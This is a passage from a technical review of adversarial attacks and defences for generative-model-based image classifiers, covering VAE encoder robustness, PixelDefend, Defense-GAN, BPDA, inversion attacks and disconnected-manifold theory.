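Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both recurrence and attention make DRAW more resistant. The output attacks support this only partly. Without attention, 16-step DRAW scores 75 when the attacker matches codes but 26 when the attacker matches outputs, about the same as a plain VAE. An attacker can choose either method, so the lower score matters. By that measure, recurrence without attention raises the score only from 19 to 26, and the near-perfect 95 falls to 47.

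No attack in the study reproduced a target convincingly without visibly changing the input. This should reassure defenders only a little, because these attacks had to reproduce one particular image, whereas an attacker facing a classifier only needs an output with the wrong label.

### Noisier and smoother encoders

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, trace the weakness to encoders that add too little noise. With almost no noise, a powerful VAE can behave like a lookup table, in which neighbouring codes decode into unrelated images. More noise makes the codes of different images overlap, so the model must give similar images similar codes to reconstruct them.

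To get more overlap, they used an existing variant called the β-TCVAE, which subtracts an extra penalty from the VAE objective:

(β − 1) · KL( q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The penalty is zero when the dimensions of the code are independent, and in practice it also raises the encoder's noise. A high β blurs the reconstructions, so Willetts and colleagues also built the Seatbelt-VAE, which has several layers of codes and a generator that uses all of them.

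On images of chairs and 3D faces, a latent-matching attacker's final loss grew by a factor of about 10⁷ with the Seatbelt-VAE at the highest β. The effect on classification was smaller. Under attack, a classifier that used the latent codes of CIFAR-10 images had 39% accuracy with a Seatbelt-VAE, 26% with a β-TCVAE and 16% with an ordinary VAE. Without an attack, the accuracies were about 48%, 49% and 57%, all far below the roughly 95% of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier.

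The attack in these tests used the repaired model's weights and targeted every layer of codes at once. But it only moved the code towards that of an image from another class and never used the classifier's loss, so it was not a full white-box attack on the system.

In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) attacked the single-layer β-TCVAE using the classifier's loss. At ℓ∞ ≤ 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 8% for an ordinary VAE. The repair also gave no consistent benefit against attacks on the encoder alone. They did not run these tests on the Seatbelt-VAE, so its advantage may be real, but nobody has shown that it survives the more relevant attack, which uses the classifier's loss.

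The two-dimensional example suggests one reason noise in the code may not be enough. Every natural input has x2 = 0, so the encoder's weight on x2 has no effect during training, however much noise the encoder adds to z. Noise may not help the generator either. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, Lu and Chen (2023) altered the codes directly, as someone who intercepts them in transmission might, and found that autoencoders with no noise in the encoder were more robust than VAEs.

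A more direct way to smooth an encoder is to train it on attacked images. Kuzina and colleagues quote results for one such method, Smooth Encoders, on MNIST digits in seven colours. When trained with an attack limit of 0.1, it classified 89% of digits correctly under attacks with ℓ∞ ≤ 0.1, but only 2% at 0.2. Raising the training limit to 0.2 raised accuracy at 0.2 to 87%. These attacks went through both the encoder and the classifier, so the figures are more convincing than those for the Seatbelt-VAE. However, Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the original papers, because the reported reconstruction errors were about five times those of their own VAE.

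### Certified limits on the reconstruction

A function is Lipschitz with constant M if its output never moves more than M times as far as its input. In the two-dimensional example, the encoder's constant is √17 ≈ 4.1. Limiting both the encoder and the decoder to a constant of 1 would force the encoder's weight on x2 to zero, if the model still had to reconstruct clean data. Limiting only the encoder would not be enough, because it could shrink all the codes and the decoder could stretch them again.

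Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, build such limits into every layer. Let the decoder have constant a and the encoder's mean have constant b, and fix the encoder's noise at σ. They prove that for any change δ to any input, the probability that the reconstruction moves by more than r is at most

a² · ( b² · ‖δ‖² + 4 · ‖σ‖² ) / r².

If the reconstruction has to stay within r with probability p, rearranging this bound gives a safe radius for the attack:

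R = √( (1 − p) · (r/a)² − 4 · ‖σ‖² ) / b

The designer can choose every quantity on the right-hand side before training. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) gave an earlier margin that held only to first order.

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, which none of the other repairs can offer. It is weak in practice, though. Barrett and colleagues used r = 8 and p = 0.5 in their main experiments. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and constants of 5, about the smallest that still gave usable reconstructions, the formula gives

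R = √( 0.5 · 1.6² − 0.04 ) / 5 ≈ 0.22.

That is about a tenth of the average change that defeated MagNet on MNIST. The reconstruction may still move by 8, the same distance as turning 64 pixels from black to white, which is easily enough to make a different digit. The certificate therefore does not guarantee that the class stays the same unless the classifier is constant over that whole distance.

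The models did better in tests than the proof guarantees. Barrett and colleagues attacked the trained models by searching for the input change that would move the reconstruction furthest, and the Lipschitz-limited VAEs withstood larger changes on average than a standard VAE. The gain came with worse reconstructions, and it disappeared when the Lipschitz constant was above about 10. The experiments used small fully connected networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

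### Correcting the code after an attack

Kuzina and colleagues leave the VAE as it is and correct its codes at test time. They suppose that an attack pushes the code to a place that the model itself considers improbable for that image. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code z given an attacked image xₐ is

p(z|xₐ) ∝ p(xₐ|z) · p(z),

which depends on the generator and the prior but not on the encoder. The defence starts from the encoder's code and runs Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This method takes many partly random steps, guided by gradients, and ends up spending most of its time where p(z|xₐ) is high.

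In the two-dimensional example, this correction would move the code back to the right class. The encoder gives the attacked input (0.94, −0.24) a code of about 0, but the output (z, 0) closest to that input has z = 0.94. The prior would pull the corrected code only slightly towards zero.

The theory supports this for very small attacks. Kuzina and colleagues bound the distance between the corrected codes and the encoder's codes for the clean image by the sum of three terms. The first shrinks as the chain runs longer. The second measures the encoder's existing error on the clean image. The third goes to zero as the attack shrinks, but the theorem doesn't give its size for any particular attack budget.

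They then tested the correction with a linear classifier that takes the codes as input. They computed the attack with PGD through the encoder and classifier, leaving out the correction.

| Task | No attack, plain VAE | No attack, corrected | ℓ∞ ≤ 0.1, plain VAE | ℓ∞ ≤ 0.1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 76% | 8% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78% | 56% | 0% | 14% |
| Coloured MNIST, digit | 100% | 42% | 4% | 16% |
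| Coloured MNIST, colour | 100% | 100% | 6% | 68% |

Only colour recognition recovered well. With no attacker present, accuracy on coloured digits fell from 100% to 42%. The paper's abstract states that performance on clean inputs does not decrease, which is true of reconstruction error but not of classification. The correction is also slow. With 500 steps, it took about 0.05 seconds per MNIST image instead of 0.0001, and over 30 seconds per CelebA image with NVAE, a large VAE with many layers of codes.

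These main tests assume an attacker who does not know about the correction. Kuzina and colleagues consider this reasonable because the defence needs the generator, which an attacker may not have. They also ran a smaller test of a white-box attack, which has access to the generator and takes the Monte Carlo steps into account. This attack tried to move the corrected code as far as possible and largely failed. The reconstructions of the original and attacked images were about as similar to each other as the images themselves. When very large changes to the input were allowed, the attack began to alter the digit itself, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9, as one would expect if the defence left no easier way to move the code.

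But the test has a serious weakness. It cannot show whether the attack failed because the correction works or because the attack's gradients were too noisy. The chain takes a different random path after each gradient step, which Kuzina and colleagues themselves suggest makes the attack harder to learn. They do not describe using Expectation over Transformation, the standard remedy. The attack also targeted the code, not the classifier.

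### Encoder attacks on latent diffusion models

Recent evidence on fragile encoders comes from latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which compress an image with a VAE and run the generation process in the latent space. Artists and photographers can add faint changes to their pictures to stop other people from editing or imitating them with such a model. These changes are attacks on the encoder, so a robust encoder would help the person trying to edit the picture.

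*CAT* (2025) found that each of several protection methods distorted the latent code more than random noise with the same budget. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes small experiments that trace the weakness to the encoder. PGD became much less effective when it altered the latent code directly, without the encoder's gradients. Differences inside the denoising network grew at first, then faded before the output.

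Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, used adversarial training to make Stable Diffusion's encoder more robust. At each step they used PGD, with ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, to find a change to the image that spoiled its reconstruction, then trained the encoder so that the changed image still decoded to the clean one. An extra loss term kept the encoder's codes for clean images close to the original ones, so that the rest of the model still worked.

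The measure of success was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. The FID between edits of unprotected pictures and edits of the same pictures with protection fell from 221 to 68 for the protection method PhotoGuard, from 146 to 61 for Mist and from 86 to 57 for Glaze. Reconstructions of clean images got slightly better on most measures.

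These are large improvements, but in their main account of the experiment Lee and colleagues do not say whether they made new protective changes for the repaired encoder. If they reused the changes made for the original encoder, the results show only that old attacks transfer poorly to the repaired one, and the experiment tested an attacker who did not know about the repair.

*VOID* (2026) tests the opposite case, in which the editor adapts to the protection. VOID alters a picture so that the encoder's distribution over codes becomes much wider. The adaptive editor fine-tunes the encoder, decoder and denoising network together, using the protected picture as the target because it looks almost the same as the clean one. Progress stalled for more than 70 steps, apparently because the inflated noise made the gradients unstable. A penalty that pulled the codes back towards the prior sped up training,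 but the edited pictures were still badly blurred. An encoder attack can therefore still work after one compute-heavy attempt to fine-tune the editor, though this doesn't show that VOID would defeat an encoder like Lee and colleagues', which was trained on 100,000 clean images and fresh attacks on them.

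## Does searching for the latent code, instead of encoding, stop the attacker?

An encoder gives an attacker usable gradients, and small changes to an image can move its code a long way. A defender can avoid relying on an encoder by searching for a clean version of each input. Two well-known defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, do this. Both appeared at the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR, and their designers reported high accuracy against the attacks they tried. To follow gradients through either search, an attacker has to work out how its result would shift if the input changed slightly, which is not easy.

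### How the two searches work

PixelDefend relies on a PixelCNN, which goes through an image in reading order and predicts each value from the ones before it. The probability of a whole image X is the product of these predictions:

p(X) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Finding the most probable image near the input would take far too much computation, so Song and colleagues settle for a greedy search. On CIFAR-10 it handles each value x as follows:

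1. List the allowed replacements, from x − 16 to x + 16 on the 0–255 scale.
2. Ask the PixelCNN how probable each one is, given the values already chosen.
3. Keep the most probable one and move on to the next value.

PixelDefend chooses the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image one at a time, and each choice affects the later ones. Combined with an ordinary classifier, it had 46% accuracy under the strongest attack at ℓ∞ ≤ 8/255, compared with 0% for the classifier alone. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. All these attacks used gradients from the classifier alone, without PixelDefend's purification step.

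Defense-GAN searches among latent codes. It starts from a random code z₀ and repeats the update

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖₂²

for 200 steps, where η is the step size. It does this from 10 random starts, keeps the code with the smallest error and classifies the resulting image. The restarts matter because a single run often gets stuck at a poor match. In one MNIST test with 100 steps, Samangouei and colleagues used adversarial examples made on a substitute model, and accuracy rose from 53% with one start to 95% with 20. More steps helped only up to a point. Accuracy under attack was 93% with 400 steps and 91% with 1,600, because a long search begins to reproduce the adversarial change as well as the digit.

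In the Defense-GAN paper's white-box tests on MNIST, the defence kept between 92% and 99% accuracy, depending on the classifier and the attack, while MagNet never exceeded 19%. The attacker even knew the random starting codes.

### Why the searches seemed safe

Differentiating Defense-GAN's update rule shows what an attacker is up against. Let ℓ be the reconstruction error ‖G(z) − x‖₂² and let Dₜ be the matrix of derivatives of zₜ with respect to the input x. Then

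Dₜ₊₁ = (I − η·Hₜ) · Dₜ − η·Bₜ

where H holds the second derivatives of ℓ with respect to z, and B holds the derivatives of ∇_z ℓ with respect to x. The starting code doesn't depend on the input, so D₀ = 0. By the end of the search, the contribution of the first step has passed through 199 matrices of the form I − ηH. If these shrink it, it vanishes, and if they stretch it, it can grow until the numbers are useless. The attacker also has to store the intermediate results of all 200 steps.

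Samangouei and colleagues concluded that a longer search makes Defense-GAN more robust, because one classifier's accuracy under a single-step attack rose from 94.7% with 25 search steps to 98.8% with 200. But a 25-step search reconstructs even clean images badly. With no attack, another of their classifiers had 92.7% accuracy with 25 steps and 98.6% with 200. Better reconstruction could therefore explain most of the apparent gain in robustness.

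Song and colleagues gave three reasons to think that an attack on the whole PixelDefend system would be hard. First, they had attacked the search by writing it out as one very deep differentiable network, but the gradients vanished, and after about 10 hours of computation the 100 attacked images were identical to the originals. Second, when they tried to raise an image's probability with a standard gradient-based optimiser, they usually lowered it, so the PixelCNN's probability surface seemed too rugged for gradient methods. Third, they had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so a change that makes an image more probable is unlikely to also fool the classifier. They released their code and invited attacks.

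None of this shows that adversarial examples are absent or even rare. The failed attack was one way of computing gradients, and its running time is a weak defence because, as Athalye and colleagues argue, a defence isn't more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The ruggedness depended on how the PixelCNN represents pixel values. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* replaced the 256 separate probabilities for each value with a smooth distribution, and gradient descent then found more probable images. The separate training doesn't force the attacker to make the input more probable, because PixelDefend doesn't reject improbable images. The attacker needs only a purified image that the classifier gets wrong.

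### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step with no meaningful derivative. PixelDefend picks the most probable value from a list. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the pick unchanged, which gives a derivative of zero, and occasionally makes it jump.
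- **Stochastic gradients** depend on random numbers drawn at test time, such as Defense-GAN's random starting codes.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation, such as a search loop written out step by step.

A defence can have more than one of these problems. Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend and Defense-GAN in the last group, but attacked both with BPDA, which they had devised for shattered gradients. BPDA lets the attacker avoid differentiating through the search.

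### How BPDA works

Call the purifier g and the classifier's loss L. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss of the defended system is

∇ₓ L(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇L(g(x))

The attacker can easily compute the last factor by running the real purifier, however long that takes, and taking the ordinary gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image. The only difficult factor is J_g, the matrix of derivatives of the purifier.

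Designers build purifiers to leave an image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x. If g(x) were exactly x for every input, J_g would be the identity matrix, and the formula would reduce to

∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇L evaluated at g(x)

This is the special case of BPDA that treats the purifier as the identity on the backward pass. In each round, the attacker purifies the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies that gradient to the unpurified image. The general version replaces the hard-to-differentiate step with any differentiable function that has similar outputs. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes one option, which is to train a neural network to imitate the step and use the network's gradients.

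The replacement applies only to the backward pass. The attacker still runs the real purifier forward, so they take each gradient at the image the classifier will receive and can check whether the attack has succeeded. When Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend in both directions, the attack failed completely because it targeted a different system. Replacing only the backward pass still makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

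### When the identity is a good substitute

Rounding is a favourable case for the identity approximation. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. The output is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so its exact derivative is zero there and doesn't help the attacker. Over several steps, though, the output rises as fast as the input. The identity function has the same overall slope, so its derivative is more useful to the attacker than the exact one.

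PixelDefend is also fairly close to the identity function, because its search can't change any pixel value by more than 16 out of 255. That limit applies to attacked images too, so an attacker can't make the purifier produce an output that looks nothing like its input.

Projection onto a generator's range is a less favourable case for BPDA, even if the generator reproduces natural images perfectly. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, the projection g sends (x1, x2) to (x1, 0), and the classifier then computes sign(x1 + 5·x2). Every natural input satisfies g(x) = x, but the derivative of g isn't the identity, because changing x2 has no effect on the output. The true gradient of the defended score is (1, 0), while BPDA gives (1, 5).

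An attacker at (1, 0) who follows the BPDA gradient moves in the direction (−1, −5). To bring x1 down to 0, they have to travel

√(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1,

although a change of 1 straight along the axis would do. Most of the movement is in x2, where the projection erases it.

The same thing happens with more dimensions. For an image on or very near the range, the derivative of an exact projection is a matrix P that keeps only the directions in which the range extends. The true gradient is P·∇L, and BPDA uses ∇L. The BPDA step still raises the loss to first order, since its overlap with the true gradient is ‖P·∇L‖², which is never negative. The attack can therefore succeed, but it uses part of its ℓ2 budget on changes that the projection removes. It probably wastes more when the latent code is short, because P then keeps fewer directions.

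Measurements in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) fit this account. On clean images, blurring filters and JPEG compression stayed close to the identity, and BPDA worked relatively well against them. Diffusion purifiers made larger structured changes, and BPDA was much less effective. Researchers still use the identity version of BPDA against diffusion purifiers because exact gradients take a lot of time and memory (*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, 2025). High accuracy in such a test is weak evidence of robustness, since the attack's gradients may be poor.

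### What BPDA did to PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

By treating PixelDefend as the identity on the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 46% to 9%, at the original budget of ℓ∞ ≤ 0.031 (about 8/255). They also found that PixelDefend combined with an adversarially trained classifier was no more robust than that classifier alone, which had 47% accuracy. Song and colleagues had reported 70% for a similar combination, though with a different form of adversarial training.

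A separate attack that uses no gradients at all gave nearly the same result. *Adversarial Risk* describes a method called SPSA, which estimates a slope by trial. The attacker draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, runs the whole defence on x + c·v and on x − c·v for a small number c, and calculates

( L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v) ) / 2c · v

Averaging this over many random vectors gives a usable direction, however the defence works internally. At ε = 8/255, PixelDefend had 75% accuracy against adversarial examples transferred from the undefended classifier and 10% against SPSA.

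The agreement is persuasive because the attacks have little in common. BPDA could in principle fail or succeed because of its approximation, but SPSA only compares outputs of the real system. Neither experiment used the original PixelDefend exactly. Athalye and colleagues substituted a newer PixelCNN that had trained weights available, and the SPSA experiment replaced the greedy search with a gradient-based one. Both substitutions are unlikely to have introduced the same weakness. The long search had kept earlier attacks from finding adversarial examples, but the examples still existed. SPSA also takes a lot of computation here, since each trial involves a complete purification, so a longer run might find more errors.

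BPDA did much less well against Defense-GAN. It succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images, leaving 55% accuracy. The budget was generous, too. Athalye and colleagues give it as 0.0051, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the number of pixels, so the ordinary ℓ2 norm is

0.0051 × 784 ≈ 4.0.

That is nearly twice the average change that defeated MagNet on the same dataset. The accuracies of 92% or more that Samangouei and colleagues reported do not hold if the attacker may make changes of this size, but the attack still failed on more than half the images.

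The 55% figure might have been higher with Defense-GAN's original settings. Jalal and colleagues point out that Athalye and colleagues ran the search for 20,000 steps, whereas the original used 200. A shorter search gives reconstructions that vary a lot from run to run, which makes an attack harder to aim, and a very long one may reproduce more of the adversarial change.

BPDA only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN because it was bad at finding adversarial examples, not because the defence had removed many of them. Jalal and colleagues later showed this by searching among the generator's own outputs, which cut accuracy to 3% at the same budget. Their attack avoids differentiating Defense-GAN's search for the latent code, so it doesn't show how much of BPDA's poor performance came from treating that search as the identity.

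### Replaying the end of the search

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, estimate the derivative that BPDA leaves out. Their inversion attack looks for the smallest change that makes a chosen wrong class y′ score at least as high as the true class y:

minimise over x′: ‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ · max( h_y(ẑ; x′) − h_y′(ẑ; x′), 0 )

Here ẑ is the code the defence's search returns for x′, h gives the class scores, and a binary search sets the weight λ. The gradient of this objective depends on dẑ/dx′, which measures how the search result changes with the image.

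There is an exact formula for it. At the end of a perfect search, the gradient ∇_z ℓ is zero, and it has to stay zero when the image changes slightly. Differentiating that condition gives H·(dẑ/dx′) + B = 0, so

dẑ/dx′ = −H⁻¹ · B.

This requires the attacker to invert H every time they update the image, which is slow when the latent code is long.

Chen and colleagues avoid the inversion by viewing the search as a dynamical system, meaning a state that moves through time by a fixed rule. The state is the code, the rule is one gradient-descent step, and the image is a parameter of the rule. The end point is then an ordinary function of the image. Differentiating all the steps would bring back the vanishing gradients, but a search that starts close to its end point needs only a few steps. The attack creates such a start by going backwards:

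1. Run the defence's search as usual to find ẑ.
2. From ẑ, take five steps that increase the reconstruction error, ending at a nearby code.
3. Treat that code as a fixed starting point and take five ordinary search steps back to ẑ.
4. Differentiate through those five steps only, and use the result to update the image.

They choose the largest step size that still lets the replay return to ẑ, because longer steps capture more information about the shape of the error.

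The earlier recursion for D explains why such a short replay can be enough. Near the end of the search, H and B hardly change. Writing A for I − ηH, the derivative after T steps is

D_T = −η · ( I + A + A² + … + A^(T−1) ) · B

If the search is stable, this sum taken to infinity equals −H⁻¹·B, the exact answer. The replay computes the first few terms of the sum. Chen and colleagues prove a result of this kind, assuming that ẑ is a true minimum, the step size is small enough for the curvature of ℓ, and the replay starts close to ẑ.

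The accuracy of the truncated sum depends on the curvature. In a direction where H has curvature h, five steps recover a share 1 − (1 − ηh)⁵ of the true derivative. This share is 97% when ηh = 0.5 but only 23% when ηh = 0.05. The replay therefore underestimates how far the code moves in directions where the reconstruction error is nearly flat.

In the two-dimensional example, even a poor estimate of the size gives the right direction. The generator outputs (z, 0), so the error is (z − x1)² + x2². With η = 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the distance between z and x1, and five steps give

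dz/dx1 = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 and dz/dx2 = 0.

The attacker's gradient is (0.67, 0), which points along the axis. By following it from (1, 0), the attacker reaches the boundary with a change of 1, compared with 5.1 under BPDA.

The attack starts from both the original image and a misclassified image in the generator's range, and keeps whichever result needs the smaller change. Chen and colleagues also train an encoder to provide starting codes for the main search, which cuts it from 300 steps to 150. They don't use the encoder's gradients, because its codes are less accurate than those the search finds. Each update takes about half as much computation as in BPDA and about a hundredth as much as in NES, a gradient-free method similar to SPSA that needs 50 searches per update.

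### Results against Defense-GAN

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues varied the length of Defense-GAN's latent code and measured the average ℓ2 change that each attack needed:

| Length of latent code | Inversion attack | BPDA | BPDA ÷ inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.76 | 11.60 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 5.64 | 9.24 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 5.57 | 7.13 | 1.3 |

Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so these figures should be halved for comparison with the 0-to-1 scale used elsewhere.

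Under the inversion attack, shortening Defense-GAN's code raises the required change by only 3%. In the BPDA column it rises from 7.13 to 11.60, which makes the shorter code look much more robust. Nearly all of that apparent benefit came from BPDA's bad gradients. Chen and colleagues explain that a generator with a short code reproduces images less accurately, so the assumption g(x) ≈ x holds less well. The directions that projection deletes would have a similar effect on the numbers. Chen and colleagues suspect that BPDA did as well as it did for Athalye and colleagues only because that generator had a powerful 128-dimensional code.

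The inversion attack also lowered accuracy more than BPDA and NES did for the same amount of change, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It applies to other defences that search for a code, including Analysis by Synthesis, a classifier with a separate VAE for each class.

Each experiment used only 100 images and two classes (3s and 5s for MNIST, planes and horses for CIFAR-10). With ten classes, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of nine wrong answers and may need a smaller change, so the distances in the table probably don't apply to the full task. The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable because both faced the same defence and used the same objective and number of updates.

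Chen and colleagues describe the protection Defense-GAN still offers against the inversion attack as comparable to adversarial training. This is roughly compatible with the 3% accuracy that Jalal and colleagues measured, because they allowed larger changes to the image. On the 0-to-1 scale, the inversion attack needed an average change of about 2.8, while Jalal and colleagues allowed up to 4.0. Defense-GAN can force an attacker to make larger changes than a bare classifier would, yet still fail almost completely at the larger limit.

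Chen and colleagues also looked at the images that Defense-GAN's search returned for their adversarial examples. Many were ambiguous shapes that belonged to neither class, although under the manifold argument they should have looked like ordinary digits, even if sometimes the wrong ones. The generator can produce such shapes from some codes, which Chen and colleagues call holes in the latent space, and training a classifier on real digits doesn't ensure that it will label these shapes correctly. They tried to close the holes by adding a term to the search that favours codes resembling typical draws from the prior, but the generator still produced images unlike any real digit.

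## Do adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs?

Defense-GAN is hard to attack because its search for a latent code is difficult to differentiate through. An attacker can avoid this difficulty by submitting an image that the generator can produce. If the classifier mislabels some of these images that are close enough to natural ones, the defence fails however well its search works.

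### Choosing a code instead of pixels

An ordinary attack adjusts the pixels of an image x′. The attacker can instead set x′ = G(z) and adjust the code z:

maximise over z: L(C(G(z)), y), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ ≤ ε

A perfect projector P replaces its input with the generator's nearest output. If the input is already an output G(z), then P(G(z)) = G(z), and the defended system gives it the same label as the bare classifier. The attacker needs only the gradient J_Gᵀ · ∇L, where J_G is the generator's Jacobian and L is the attacker's loss on the classifier. Computing it doesn't require differentiating through the projector's search. Rejecting inputs with a high reconstruction error doesn't help, because the error of G(z) is zero, lower than that of almost any natural image.

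If the generator's closest output to x is at distance η, an attacker restricted to generated images must use at least η of the budget ε. When η exceeds ε, no generated image is within the budget, but a generator that poor would probably also reduce accuracy on clean images.

Attackers now use the same idea with much larger generative models. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimises the latent code of a diffusion model's VAE. The VAE's decoder tends to produce smooth, coherent changes, and the resulting adversarial examples transfer well between classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an attack that takes PGD steps in pixel space and, after each one, uses a diffusion model to move the image back towards natural images.

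### Searching for two codes at once

The "overpowered" attack of Jalal and colleagues drops the natural image and looks for two codes:

maximise over z and z′: L(C(G(z)), C(G(z′))), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

The loss is high when the classifier's outputs for the two generated images are very different. The distance limit is the earlier bound for Invert and Classify, where η is that defence's rejection threshold. The maximum loss under this limit therefore bounds the damage that any attack within the budget ε can do. The attack is overpowered because the attacker chooses both images and, in effect, what the search returns for each.

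A low maximum would be good evidence of robustness, but a high one doesn't prove that a real attack exists. Jalal and colleagues ran the search against a gender classifier on CelebA faces. About 93% of the pairs met the distance limit, and 57% of those received different labels. Yet none of the pairs changed the label when run through the complete defence. Jalal and colleagues attribute this to the defence's imperfect search, which doesn't return exactly the image it receives. They also state that the attack cuts Invert and Classify's accuracy to 0%, but this figure presumably applies to an attacker who controls the search.

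### How the attack cut Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%

To defeat a real system, Jalal and colleagues had to start from a given test image and allow for an inexact search. They solved

maximise over z: E[ ℓ( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ ) ], subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

where τ is Gaussian noise and ℓ is the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class. Dividing τ by its own length leaves a random direction, so the noise always moves the image by a distance σ. This noise stands in for the errors of Defense-GAN's search. If the classifier still mislabels an image after many small random moves, it will probably mislabel the slightly different image that the search returns. The method is Expectation over Transformation with a cheap imitation of the defence's randomness.

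The attack runs as follows:

1. Find the code whose output is closest to the test image, and start there.
2. Average the loss over 100 noise draws and move the code in the direction that raises it.
3. Raise the penalty on distance whenever the image exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then restart several times and keep the code with the highest loss.
5. Submit G(z) to the real Defense-GAN.

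The distance limit corresponds to an ordinary ℓ2 norm of about 4.0, the size of change at which BPDA had left 55% accuracy. The limit is slightly stricter here because Jalal and colleagues made 0.0051 the maximum change for every image, whereas it was the average in the BPDA experiment. With σ = 0.5, Defense-GAN correctly labelled only 3% of the 10,000 MNIST test images.

That test used the same long search as the BPDA experiment. With the shorter search from the original Defense-GAN paper, the reconstructions vary more between runs, so Jalal and colleagues tried six larger values of σ on each image. Accuracy was 5%. Morlock and Wang (2020) explain in *MAD-VAE* that this score counts an image as correct only if the defence withstands the attack at every noise setting. In their own test of a related defence, this scoring gave 33.5% accuracy, while counting every attacked image separately gave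 44.4%. The stricter score is reasonable for a white-box attacker, who can try all the settings on a private copy of the defence and submit the image that works. But when the outcome depends on the defence's random starting codes, the extra tries also give the attacker more chances to succeed by luck.

### Why a generator has bad outputs

Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, ask whether a picture of a bird can change gradually into a picture of a cat without passing through images that are neither. If it can't, natural images form separate pieces. A Gaussian prior covers the whole latent space, which is connected, and a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. A continuous generator that produces both birds and cats must therefore also produce images in between.

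A one-dimensional example shows how often this happens. Suppose that natural inputs take only two values, −1 for one class and +1 for the other. Let z be standard normal and let G(z) = tanh(kz), a smooth curve that rises from −1 to +1 and gets steeper as k grows. The output lies strictly between −0.9 and 0.9 when

|z| < artanh(0.9)/k ≈ 1.47/k.

This happens for about 23% of codes when k = 5 and about 2.3% when k = 50. The share is never zero for finite k, because the interval always has some width.

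Such outputs are useful to an attacker if the classifier's boundary is too close to the natural data. Any threshold between −1 and +1 labels all the natural data correctly, so training might well leave it at 0.9. An attacker can then move the natural input 1 to 0.89, and even a perfect projector leaves it there, because 0.89 is an output of the generator. With k = 50 the generator produces values near 0.89 about a tenth as often as with k = 5. Making these values rarer doesn't protect the classifier, because the attacker chooses the output deliberately.

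Choosing a better generator can't remove the problem. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, consider a continuous generator whose output never moves more than L times as far as its code. If two classes are a distance D apart, moving from one to the other means changing the code by at least D/L, and the outputs along the way belong to neither class. For two equally common classes with D = 2, their bound implies that at least about 16% of outputs lie outside the data when L = 5, and 1.6% when L = 50. The bound holds for latent codes of any length. Under further assumptions, they show that if the generator covers every class, the share of outputs inside the data falls towards zero as the number of classes grows. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) likewise concludes that training can't eliminate a continuous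 generator's error on disconnected data.

Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, extend the argument to noisy data, which has no sharp edges. They define high-density regions as those where the probability density is at least some threshold λ. The data has n_X separate pieces, far enough apart that noise doesn't merge them, and the prior is a mixture of n_Z Gaussians. They prove that if n_Z < n_X, then for a suitable λ the real data and the outputs of any continuous generator have different numbers of high-density regions. So at least one point is in a high-density region of the generator's distribution but not of the real one. Invert and Classify can return such a point as its cleaned image.

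The theorem doesn't guarantee an adversarial example. The extra point may lie too far from any natural image for the attacker to reach, or the classifier may give it a reasonable label. In the one-dimensional example, with a threshold at 0, the attacker would have to move the input by 1, halfway to the other class, even though the generator produces every value between the two classes.

### Giving each class its own part of the prior

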